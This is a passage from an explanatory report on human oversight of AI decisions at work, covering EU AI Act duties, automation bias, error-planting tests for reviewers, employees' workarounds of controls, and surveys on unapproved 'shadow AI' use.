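For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

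Article 26 sets out the employer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk as defined in Article 79 of the Act. But the article leaves deployers free to organize their own resources.

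Neither article sets a minimum time per case or expressly protects a reviewer from punishment for overruling the system. One could argue that a reviewer with 36 seconds per file lacks "necessary support", or that one who loses her bonus for disagreeing with the system lacks real authority. But a court or regulator would have to accept this, and the firm could reply that the law lets it decide how to staff the work.

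The duty on automation bias may be especially weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause over-reliance. An employer controls much of that context, including workload and bonuses. The Python experiment suggests another limit, because participants missed most of the hidden errors even though they knew the automatic checks were incomplete.

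These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, from December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. The date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, is August 2, 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amendment also weakened a separate training duty. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures to support that knowledge, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

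Even then, the invented insurer might not have to comply when it refuses claims. The Act treats AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as high-risk. The law firm William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines exclude systems used only to manage claims from that category.

### Can a required check do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they assumed people could oversee the algorithms, although the evidence suggested that people mostly couldn't. Such policies give officials and the public false confidence, and help agencies justify algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject. They also let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors to the person who was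 supposed to catch them. Green proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit both justifications to public review.

A weak check catches more errors than no check, but whether this answers Green's argument depends on what the firm would have done without the reviewer. Suppose claims handlers working without AI wrongly refuse 100 customers a week, while the AI system drafts 200 wrong refusals. If reviewers catch 39% of those, as the programmers did with hidden errors, 122 still reach customers. If the insurer would have bought the system anyway, the reviewers spare 78 customers a week. But if the board approved the purchase only because a person would check every refusal, 22 more customers a week are wrongly refused than without AI, partly because of the check.

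Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible, but they treat it as something organizations can design and test. They define oversight as effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also want several layers of oversight. For example, one reviewer corrects single outputs, while another looks for patterns across thousands of them and can have the system retrained. The second reviewer can spot that the system refuses one group of customers too often, even when no individual file looks wrong.

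Both positions require evidence that the check works. They differ mainly on what should happen in the meantime. Green would not let the agency use the algorithm until it has that evidence, whereas a firm that follows Gaube and colleagues could start with a reviewer and improve the arrangement as it learns. The second approach is reasonable where mistakes are easy to reverse. It is harder to defend for a refusal of medical care, especially if the managers who would have to report that the check is failing are the ones who promised the savings.

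### Planting errors on purpose

Airports can get such evidence from software on some X-ray machines, which inserts the image of a weapon into the picture of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener flags it, and then notifies the screener that it was a test. The insurer could do the same with wrong refusals, as long as it removes them before they reach a customer.

Planted errors would also let it estimate how many real ones its reviewers miss. Suppose the reviewers stop 150 wrong refusals in a week and catch 75 of 100 planted ones. If they catch real errors at the same 75% rate, there were about 200 wrong refusals and about 50 got through. This estimate is rough, because with 100 planted errors the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 67% to 83%, which means between about 30 and 75 missed refusals. With four reviewers, each would see only 25 planted errors a week, too few to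 fairly rank or discipline anyone on a single week's results.

Reviewers' scores depend heavily on which errors the firm plants. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 75% of the hidden errors in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A head of claims who chose the planted errors could get almost any score she wanted, so somebody outside her department should choose them, preferably from mistakes that customers' appeals have exposed. The firm should also plant correct refusals that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by overruling the AI every time.

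Tests like these may improve people's checking as well as measure it. Halfway through the Python experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They had fixed 28% of the hidden errors before that, and afterward they fixed 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they targeted them better and more often understood the results. One participant said that failing a task had made them think "there might be a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. However, every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain some or all of the improvement. Their confidence hardly changed, even though they had just seen their mistakes.

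Firms can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. Dissanayake and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance on AI. The insurer's reviewer could read the customer's file and record her own decision before the draft appears. That would take far longer than skimming the draft, so the insurer might require this only for a random sample of files, or for those where a wrong refusal would do the most harm.

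How a firm uses the results will affect whether reviewers cooperate. If missing a planted error costs someone a bonus, colleagues have good reason to warn one another about the ones they recognize, and the catch rate will rise without any improvement in the checking. A low score may mean that reviewers have too little time per file. Before blaming anyone, the insurer should test this by giving some reviewers more time.

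## Why staff work around controls: lessons from before AI

A reviewer with too little time can also skip part of the check and record it as done. This is covert non-compliance, which means breaking or bypassing a workplace rule while appearing to follow it. The Athens plant in Markus's study, with its two planning systems, is an example. Most research on this concerns rules about passwords, software and medicines, and much of it is older than today's AI tools. But the employees were in a similar situation, because somebody else wrote the rule and following it slowed down the work their bosses judged them on.

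### A limited budget for rules

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The employees weighed the burden of following a rule against what they and the company gained from it. These burdens add up, and an employee will accept only so much, a limit the paper calls the compliance budget. Once an employee reaches it, she starts to skip rules, including some she would otherwise follow.

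A simplified version says that an employee follows all her rules as long as

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ B

where each c is what one rule costs her in a day, less anything she gains from following it, and B is the most she will put up with.

Suppose a claims reviewer at the invented insurer will put up with 30 minutes a day, and four small rules already apply to her:

| Rule | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Logging in again, 20 times at 15 seconds | 5 |
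| Encrypting 6 files for outside doctors, at 1 minute each | 6 |
| Labeling 32 documents by sensitivity, at 15 seconds each | 8 |
| Online training, averaged over the year | 5 |
| Total | 24 |

She follows them all. Then the insurer asks her to copy a sentence from the customer's file each time she approves an AI draft. At 30 seconds for each of 32 approvals, this adds 16 minutes and brings the total to 40. She now has to save at least ten minutes, but they don't have to come from the new rule. If her team leader reads the sentences and nobody checks the encryption or the labels, she can save 14 minutes by skipping those two. The AI control then appears to work, but customers' medical records leave the company unencrypted.

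None of these rules is unreasonable by itself, but the departments that wrote them may never have added up the total effort they require. CyBOK's *Human Factors* (2021), which Sasse co-wrote for a cybersecurity reference work, notes that security also competes with safety, diversity training and various regulations for staff's limited patience. It repeats Beautement and colleagues' recommendation that security specialists should agree with line managers on how much time staff have for all such duties, and then decide which ones matter most.

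The limit can also change from day to day. If a deadline cuts the reviewer's tolerance to 20 minutes, even the original four rules are too many. Following rules can also have drawbacks other than lost time. The doctoral thesis *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, 2016) cites earlier work by Weirich that includes the loss of colleagues' trust and the risk of looking paranoid. For example, an employee who refuses to share a password with a colleague in a hurry loses some goodwill, even if she loses no time.

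In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a bonus for one duty draws effort away from another. The compliance budget implies that people on a flat salary will also skip rules if they face enough of them. But 17 interviews can't show how large the budget is, or whether compliance drops suddenly at a limit or declines gradually as the day's demands add up.

### Shadow security

Employees who skip a rule often put something in its place. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational, mostly in junior and lower-management jobs in Britain and the United States. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many nevertheless departed from the official rules:

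- 53 said that security measures had blocked their main task, and 43 said they had resorted to unofficial practices in response.
- 38 had worked out their own solutions because IT support was slow or access took too long to set up.
- 37 wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used, and then tried to keep the note safe.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these substitutes "shadow security". Staff devise them when they accept the purpose of a rule but think they can't follow it and still do their jobs.

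Thirteen interviewees described people using colleagues' accounts. One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed, and used other people's logins in the meantime. He got access when he was about to leave. The company's records would have attributed his work to those colleagues, so anyone using the records to find out who had done what would have blamed or credited the wrong person.

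A substitute for an official control can also make people feel safer than they are. One employee copied files onto an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterward, which he admitted "isn't perfect". Deleting a file doesn't stop an attacker from recovering it, and the researchers wondered whether he knew that.

Line managers often knew about these practices, and some prescribed their own. Fifty-seven interviewees said their teams worked out what security messages meant by talking to the manager or to one another, and 29 said managers decided who could see which data. Yet the three managers in the study had received no security training. One employee described the result as "not policy, my own best practice". Kirlappos and colleagues conclude that managers are complicit because they, too, value productivity more than security. This is plausible, since managers answer for their team's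 output, but the evidence comes mostly from their subordinates.

Some employees had tried the official route first. One had reported that a contractor was given a laptop still holding a director's files, and said that raising such issues never achieved anything. Only eight people complained that their reports went unnoticed, though another 13 saw no attempts at improvement. These complaints show that the company missed some useful warnings, but not that it usually ignored them.

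The interviewees volunteered through a company newsletter, so they may have cared more about security, or had more complaints about it, than their colleagues. The interviewers also did not ask directly about violations, and some interviewees probably did not mention their own. The counts therefore show which problems came up often in the interviews, not how many employees broke each rule.

Kirlappos's thesis, which extended the research to a second company, explains the problem partly as a conflict among three groups. Top managers want protection but may block measures that slow down production. Security managers want staff to follow the controls and may respond to violations by adding more. Bosses judge other departments on whether they meet their targets. As restrictions accumulate, staff have more reason to regard security as an obstacle, and their violations make security managers distrust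 them more.

### Shadow IT

Employees who find the official software inadequate sometimes build or buy their own. Shadow IT is software, hardware or services that people use for work without the IT department's knowledge or approval. A claims team might, for example, calculate payments in a spreadsheet that only one member understands.

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 academic works published since 2000. These were the most common themes, with the share of works that raised each:

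| Causes | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcomings of official systems (41%) | Higher productivity (33%) | Poor security or privacy (33%) |
| IT department out of step with users (41%) | Innovation (25%) | Inconsistent data and poor integration (28%) |
| Employees' own motivation and peers' behavior (30%) | Agility and flexibility (16%) | Duplication and inefficiency (26%) |

The percentages measure how often researchers mention something, not how often it happens. Only 4% of the works, for instance, mentioned a department's loss of power as a cause. In one case, staff who had lost control of their processes to a company-wide system saw a system of their own as a way to "gain back some control", a motive similar to the one Markus described. This motive may be underreported, because people who build a hidden system find it easier to tell a researcher that the official one is slow than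 to admit they wanted control.

People's jobs also affect how they judge the risks. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats from cloud services, but only four of the ten business managers were concerned about them. Business managers get the faster service, but IT managers have to deal with any breach.

Not everyone who uses shadow IT is hiding it. Another of the reviewed studies found that 80% of employees who violated IT standards didn't know they were doing so. A clear explanation of the rules might stop some of these violations. But people who know the risks may carry on anyway if the unofficial tool helps them finish their work.

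Klotz and colleagues recommend improving the official system as a remedy, but the evidence that this works is mixed. Haag and colleagues, whom they cite, found that people who used shadow systems considered the official system as useful as non-users did. If so, some employees would keep their own tools even after the IT department had fixed every fault they complained about.

Klotz and colleagues distinguish shadow IT, which a department runs without the IT department's knowledge, from business-managed IT, which it runs openly and in agreement with the IT department. The software may be identical. If the IT department doesn't know about the claims team's spreadsheet, it can only set general policies, train staff, improve its own systems and look for hidden systems. If it does know, the two departments can decide whether to keep the spreadsheet, who checks its formulas, and who takes over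 when its author leaves. The team keeps most of the benefit whether the spreadsheet is hidden or managed openly. That is a good argument against banning all systems run by departments, although Klotz and colleagues accept that a strict ban can make sense for critical processes and in highly regulated industries.

### After a hidden system comes to light

Whether employees tell the IT department about a system depends partly on what they expect the department to do next. In *Leaving the Shadow* (2020), Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner traced what happened to 27 shadow systems after their discovery, using 35 interviews that covered 17 organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland.

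| What happened to the system | Number |
|---|---|
| Another system replaced it | 11 |
| The business unit kept it | 8 |
| The IT department took it over | 4 |
| The organization shut it down without a replacement | 4 |

Almost half of the systems survived. Those that didn't usually had both technical faults and problems with the people behind them. A recycling firm's subsidiary, for example, hired a consultant to build on-board computers for routing its trucks. The technology soon became outdated, and the software company went bankrupt. The IT department got involved only after the computers were in the trucks. The firm dropped the system and postponed buying another.

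Widely used systems were harder to remove, and only two of the eight large ones disappeared. A mid-sized bank kept a market data system because it worked well and had many users, but put the IT department in charge of it, in line with the bank's strict policies. At another bank, the marketing department had its own customer database, which became official after it was discovered. The IT department wanted more control over the database but gained little real authority, because marketing blocked the change and kept developing it with an outside consultant. The bank's rules on buying IT services were loose enough to allow this.

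Fürstenau and colleagues found recurring patterns that covered 22 of the 27 systems. In 18 of those 22 cases, the business and IT departments didn't trust each other. The other four cases were all replacements. At an IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database with a chaotic structure, and nobody else could maintain it. The firm involved him in building its replacement, and he willingly contributed what he knew. A firm that simply confiscates a system loses its builder's knowledge and gives anyone with another hidden system a reason to keep quiet.

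These cases don't show how discovered systems usually end up. The researchers relied on one person's account for most of the cases, and they asked for cases that people considered critical or revealing. They also couldn't include systems that nobody had found.

### Barcodes at the bedside

Staff also work around controls that plainly protect people. Many hospitals require nurses to scan the barcodes on a medicine and the patient's wristband before giving the medicine. A computer checks both against the prescription and warns the nurse if they don't match. Several studies have found that medication errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced such systems.

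*Workarounds to barcode medication administration systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck, Telles and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes by observing nurses at work, interviewing staff and examining the systems' logs. For example, some barcodes were missing or unreadable, and scanning a wristband sometimes meant waking the patient. Nurses at the five hospitals in the study overrode the system's alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*.

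Overrides show up in the records, but other workarounds make the records look perfect. According to *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration*, Koppel and colleagues documented practices such as attaching patients' barcodes to computer carts. If a nurse scans one of those barcodes, the computer confirms a match even though nobody has checked who is in the bed. A hospital manager who looked only at the scanning rate would see full compliance.

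Direct observation gives a better idea of how common workarounds are. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used data from observers who accompanied 272 nurses at four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. The observers saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 cases in which a nurse gave a medicine. This figure isn't directly comparable with Koppel's because it covers far more than overridden alerts. It includes cases where the patient had no barcode wristband, which the nurse may not have been able to prevent.

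Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when there were six or more patients per nurse as when there were five or fewer. For example, if nurses worked around the system 40% of the time on quieter shifts, they would do so about 79% of the time on busier ones. The compliance budget predicts this effect of workload, since a nurse with more patients has less time to spare for each scan. A nurse's experience made no significant difference.

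The association doesn't prove that workload is the cause. The four hospitals used different software and averaged different numbers of patients per nurse, so a clumsy system at a busy hospital could account for part of it. The true odds ratio could be anywhere from about three to eleven. Still, the result gives managers a good reason to look at staffing before they blame nurses for carelessness. Koppel and colleagues recommended redesigning procedures so that following the rules is easier than working around them.

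### Ontario's surgical checklist

Ontario, Canada's experience with surgical checklists shows how little a compliance figure can reveal about a control's benefits. The World Health Organization's checklist has the operating team stop at set points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. In an international trial at eight hospitals, published in 2009, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced it. In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publicly report their use of a checklist, and they reported almost complete compliance.

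*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death and complication rates across more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

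Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the most likely explanation was that teams hadn't really used the checklist. Getting a surgeon to stop and listen to a nurse takes much longer than ticking a box. Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, argued that the study was too small to detect a moderate benefit, and that three months with little team training was not a fair test.

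Gawande's point about size is partly right. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, and a 20% fall would save many lives. But they rule out a benefit as large as the one in the 2009 trial, where deaths fell by almost half.

Leape's explanation would account for the result, but Urbach and colleagues did not observe what happened in operating rooms, so their study can't confirm it. Ontario's surgical teams may already have been doing most of what was on the list. The earlier trial may also have overestimated the benefit, since it had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist. If defenders of a control can always say that people didn't really use it, no disappointing result will count against it. Settling the matter would require watching a sample of operations, as the Dutch observers watched nurses, to see whether patients did better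 where teams carried out the checks properly.

### What managers can learn from a workaround

The people who write a rule may take a lack of complaints as proof that it works. Kirlappos and colleagues recommend measuring how the rule affects people's work once it is in force. CyBOK recommends also estimating beforehand how much time it will take. It borrows another idea from industrial safety, where firms investigate near misses instead of waiting for an accident. Under this approach, a manager who finds that reviewers skip a check should find out whether they could have done it and still met their targets. If they couldn't, the firm needs to change the target or the check.

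Firms can still punish violations, and research that Kirlappos cites found slightly better compliance where employees thought violations were likely to be detected. Punishment may be justified where a shortcut endangers someone and the employee had time to follow the rule. But when most people break a rule, the firm can't discipline them all, and punishing a few teaches the rest to hide their violations better. The 118 employees of the multinational spoke openly after its chief information security officer promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said.

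Firms can also let people depart from a rule openly. CyBOK describes "break the glass" policies, which let an employee open a file without permission in an emergency but flag that she did. The insurer could give reviewers a button for "not fully checked". If they used it for 30% of refusals, the board would learn that only 70% had received a full check, and the insurer could hold back the rest until somebody had time to read them. But reviewers would use the button only if it didn't count against them, and the department head, whose bonus depends on cost per claim, would have a reason to discourage it.

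As with objections to a new system, removing the practical obstacle helps show why people were breaking a rule. If nurses still don't scan wristbands once the scanners work and the ward has enough staff, they may doubt that the check is useful, or dislike having a computer record what they do. To find out, a manager would have to ask them, preferably through someone with no say in their pay.

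## Unapproved and hidden use of AI

Shadow AI means AI tools that people use for work outside their employer's approved arrangements. Using a chatbot this way takes almost no effort, whereas the shadow systems of earlier decades required somebody to build a spreadsheet or hire a consultant. A claims reviewer with four minutes per file, for example, can paste a customer's medical history into her personal ChatGPT account and have a summary in seconds.

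An employee who uses a chatbot at work is using an unapproved tool if her insurer has no policy on chatbots, and a forbidden one if it has banned them. In either case she may tell her team leader or keep quiet, and she could also hide her use of a tool that the insurer bought for her. Surveys often lump these behaviors together, which is one reason their estimates range from about a fifth of workers to over four fifths.

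### What the surveys count

The best evidence on unapproved tools comes from Germany. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) analyzed a survey of nearly 10,000 employees from the second half of 2024, weighted to match the workforce. They found that 64% used AI at work at least occasionally, but only about a third of those users said their employer had introduced the tool they considered most important. So roughly 43% of all employees mainly used AI they had found for themselves. Many of them probably broke no rule, because few German companies had rules for AI use. The share was 15% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, according to Heise's *Shadow AI in companies is increasing significantly*.

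The largest study of rule-breaking and concealment is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). It covers about 48,000 people in 47 countries, but its findings about work come from the roughly 32,000 who had jobs, according to Melbourne Business School. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% had used it in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it.

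Both figures include people who had done so "rarely" and leave out the 27% of employees who never used AI at work. The right-hand column below includes those employees.

| | Employees who use AI | All employees |
|---|---|---|
| Ever broke policy | 44% | 32% |
| Broke policy sometimes or more often | 31% | 23% |
| Ever avoided revealing AI use | 61% | 45% |
| Avoided revealing it sometimes or more often | 42% | 31% |

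Even by the strictest count, nearly a quarter of employees sometimes break their employer's rules when using AI. Some may be unsure of the rules, since 56% of users have used AI without knowing whether it was allowed.

Surveys by companies with something to sell vary more. The computer maker Lenovo asked about AI use outside the IT department's oversight, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. The online security website Cybernews asked about tools that employers had not formally approved, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. PagerDuty, whose software helps firms respond to IT failures, asked whether people had used AI while believing that company policy didn't permit it, and *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports the results. *Our Gen AI Transition*, by the government agency Jobs and Skills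 Australia, cites two commercial surveys of secret use.

| Survey | Who answered | Behavior | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Australian surveys | Workers in general; white-collar workers | Secret use | 27%; 21% |
| Lenovo | 6,000 employees of large organizations in 12 countries | Use outside IT oversight | 20–33% |
| Cybernews | Over 1,000 US employees | Use of unapproved tools | 59% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff of large companies in four countries | Use they believed was not permitted | 66% |
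| Cybernews | Executives and senior managers only | Use of unapproved tools | 93% |

Some of these results are hard to believe. Only 1% of Lenovo's respondents never used AI for work, compared with 27% in the Melbourne study about a year earlier, so Lenovo probably reached people unusually keen on technology. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of those who had gone outside company policy said they had faced formal consequences, such as a warning. Combined with the 66%, that would mean large companies had formally warned or disciplined nearly a third of their office staff over AI.

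Cybernews's figure of 59% is more plausible but doesn't show much rule-breaking or secrecy. Only 10% of its respondents said their company strictly prohibited unapproved tools, and 16% said their company actively encouraged their use. Among users who had shared possibly sensitive information with such tools, 57% said their direct manager knew about and supported their use.

Other figures count companies rather than workers. A report from MIT's Project NANDA found that employees regularly used personal AI tools at more than 90% of companies, according to Lichtenberg's *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (2025). A company with 5,000 employees could count toward that figure even if only a few of them used such tools. The report also drew on interviews with just 52 organizations and a survey of 153 senior leaders. When the German industry association Bitkom asked 604 companies about private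 AI use among their staff, 8% said it was widespread, 17% knew of isolated cases and another 17% suspected it, according to Euro Security's *Shadow AI increasingly popular among employees* (2025). These figures leave out any use that employers neither knew about nor suspected.

The software company Atlassian found in 2026 that nearly 80% of US knowledge workers were open about their AI use with managers and peers. This may be compatible with the Melbourne study's 61%, since someone who is usually open could still have kept quiet once or twice.

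### Do executives break the rules most?

An executive who buys a chatbot subscription on her own authority is using a tool that the company hasn't formally approved, but she may be entitled to do so. Cybernews's 93% figure is therefore not clear evidence that the people who set the rules break them most often.

Executives also use AI more. Senior leaders in the Gallup panel were about twice as likely as employees who manage nobody to use it often. Cybernews's figure for executives is only about 1.6 times its overall figure, so heavier use could explain the whole difference. The German survey is consistent with this explanation. People in complex jobs made up 41% of those who didn't use AI, 57% of those whose main tool came from their employer, and 60% of those who had found their own. People in these jobs were more likely to use AI, but those who did were only slightly more likely than other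 users to rely on unofficial tools.

The claim is unproven because nobody has compared executives with other staff who use AI equally often and face the same written rule. Still, 81% of PagerDuty's respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders, and 78% of senior leaders agreed. Even if they are wrong, staff who believe this have less reason to follow the rules themselves.

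### Where the sabotage figures come from

Some headlines describe shadow AI as a revolt. Fortune (2026) reported that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The numbers come from a survey of 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees by Writer, which sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence.

"Sabotage" here includes using unapproved AI tools, putting company information into public ones, skipping AI training and refusing to use AI, according to ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts*. The term therefore covers both employees who use ChatGPT instead of the company's own tool and those who refuse to use either.

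The previous year's edition gives a better idea of the proportions. Writer (2025) surveyed 800 executives and 800 employees and found that 31% of employees had engaged in sabotage. But 27% admitted to low-level acts such as entering company information into an unapproved tool, according to The Star's *Survey: Some employees are ‘sabotaging’ their company’s AI strategy* (2025). That leaves about 4% whose sabotage took only other forms. More worryingly, 16% had known of an AI security leak and not reported it.

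About one in ten said they had deliberately done poor work, tampered with performance figures or refused to use AI, according to Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI*. Even this smaller group includes both people who falsified figures and people who only refused to use AI. Some workers do deceive their employers to stop a new tool, as one of the Sialkot cutters did, but Writer's surveys can't show that this is common. Writer also sells approved AI tools, so it benefits when executives regard the use of unapproved ones as sabotage.

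### Why people hide their AI use

Some people hide their use of AI because they fear punishment, but many also expect, often correctly, that others will think less of them. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which found that people who use AI at work both expect and receive worse judgments of their competence and motivation. In the researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants rated AI users as lazier than people who got help from other sources or none. In a hiring task where participants stood to gain from choosing well, those who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

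The penalty applies to technical work too. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers judged the same piece of Python code. They rated its supposed author's competence 9% lower on average when they believed the author had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested whether workers would do a worse job to avoid such judgments. Almog hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Each earned $10, and 30% would be invited to repeat the job at double the pay. A human-resources specialist's ratings would help decide whom to invite. For a randomly chosen control group, the specialist saw only how accurate each worker was. For others, the specialist also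 saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.

| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible got about 27 more images wrong per thousand. They spent two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They knew the specialist had been told to judge them only on how accurately they would do the same AI-assisted task again. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good track record didn't help.

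Almog then let workers choose which of their traits the employer's public feedback would emphasize. When the feedback would also reveal whether they used AI more than average, the share who chose confidence in their own judgment more than doubled. They seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. In a follow-up job, workers rated one another, and their pay depended on being matched with an accurate partner. Even so, they lowered a worker's rating slightly more for three extra switches to the AI's answer than for one wrong answer.

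These freelancers couldn't hide their AI use from the specialist, so they used it less. An employee with a private account can use AI without being judged for it. The experiment involved a half-hour job for a stranger, and people may worry less about the judgment of a boss who knows their work, or more, because they have a career to protect. The experiment still gives the insurer a reason to be careful with figures on how often each reviewer agrees with the AI. The naviHealth case managers were reportedly under pressure to follow an algorithm, but a reviewer who fears looking dependent on AI may overrule drafts that are right.

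### Using AI without saying so

Many employers demand that employees use AI, even though colleagues look down on it. According to the headline of Writer's 2026 press release, 60% of companies plan to lay off employees who won't adopt AI. In the Melbourne study, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use it.

Workers who admit to using AI may be judged more harshly by their colleagues. In an experiment by Atlassian in spring 2026, 961 US knowledge workers judged the same e-mail by an imaginary colleague, with or without a note that AI had helped. Those who saw the note were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. They also rated the colleague as "10x lazier", though a tenfold difference can come from a small base, such as a rise from 2% to 20%. When the note said that AI had saved the writer time, 43% recommended the colleague,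 compared with 51% when it said that AI had helped the team. Both figures were still much lower than when there was no note.

The laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants who said their own workplace celebrated AI use. The culture may be the cause, or such workplaces may attract people who like AI. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how people react to coworkers' AI-assisted performance, argues that as AI use becomes standard practice, observers can infer less about someone from whether they use it. The penalty may therefore fade, but it was still large in Atlassian's experiment, even though 94% of workers in the company's accompanying survey used AI.

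An employee who has an AI usage target but whose colleagues are skeptical of AI does best to use it heavily and not mention it. Her employer's dashboard counts the tokens she uses, but her reports don't show which parts AI wrote. The firm could have an exact total of its AI use and still not know which decisions AI influenced.

Requiring everyone to disclose AI use may not solve this. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, analyzed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found that people protect some kinds of honesty more than others. Many checked facts and sources so that they could stand behind the result. But when AI could hide their uncertainty, workers let it do so in 93% of cases, and when it could hide how little effort the work had taken, they let it do so in 82%. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project. One AI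 system conducted the interviews and another did most of the classifying, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall contrast.

Van Nuenen and colleagues recommend that firms specify which kinds of human involvement must stay open to inspection, and to whom. The insurer needs to know whether its reviewer read the customer's file, which it can't learn from a box marked "AI used". Direct questions can help, though. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, 16 of 41 said they would disclose AI use only if the client asked, while three would avoid disclosing it at all.

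### What the firm's records leave out

Suppose the reviewer's private chatbot leaves a specialist's letter out of its summary, and she approves a wrong refusal. When the customer appeals, the insurer's log shows that she opened the file, spent four minutes on it and approved the draft. The insurer will blame her or the official drafting system, because no record mentions the chatbot.

Other parts of AI oversight go wrong in the same way:

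- The inventory of AI systems lists one tool in the claims department, although staff use several.
- The risk assessment covers how the official vendor stores medical data, but not the copies in employees' personal accounts.
- The incident log makes approved tools look worse than unapproved ones. If the official system causes ten errors and private chatbots cause 20, the log may show ten AI errors, all from the official system.
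- Tests with planted errors measure the reviewer and her chatbot together. If the chatbot's maker changes the model, her catch rate may change for no visible reason.

The human check may also be less independent than it looks. If the chatbot and the drafting system use similar models, they may overlook the same letter.

Interviews at companies that run essential services suggest that such gaps are common. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 Australian energy, water and communications organizations. Interviewees at all but one organization described unapproved AI use as widespread. Staff had put engineering drawings and regulatory submissions into public tools, and one organization's monitoring software raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. Several interviewees said executives' enthusiasm for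 AI had encouraged people to experiment before there were rules.

Approved software caused problems too, because vendors switched on new AI features without waiting for a review. One interviewee described AI analysis that revealed colleagues' pay, although nobody had opened a file they weren't allowed to see.

Nobody reported a catastrophe, and some interviewees saw this as a reason to tolerate the practice. But an organization that can't trace AI's part in a document may not recognize the harm AI causes. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues conclude that organizations can appear to comply with the rules while lacking the records to prove that they do.

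### The cost of a breach

IBM's 2025 study of data breaches puts the extra cost of shadow AI at $670,000, but accounts differ about what that number measures. Journal of Accountancy describes it as how much more a breach costs if shadow AI rather than approved AI caused it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes it as the extra cost per breach at organizations with high levels of shadow AI. On the second reading, the breach may not have involved shadow AI at all. A company that doesn't know what software its staff use may have weak security in general, which would make any breach more expensive.

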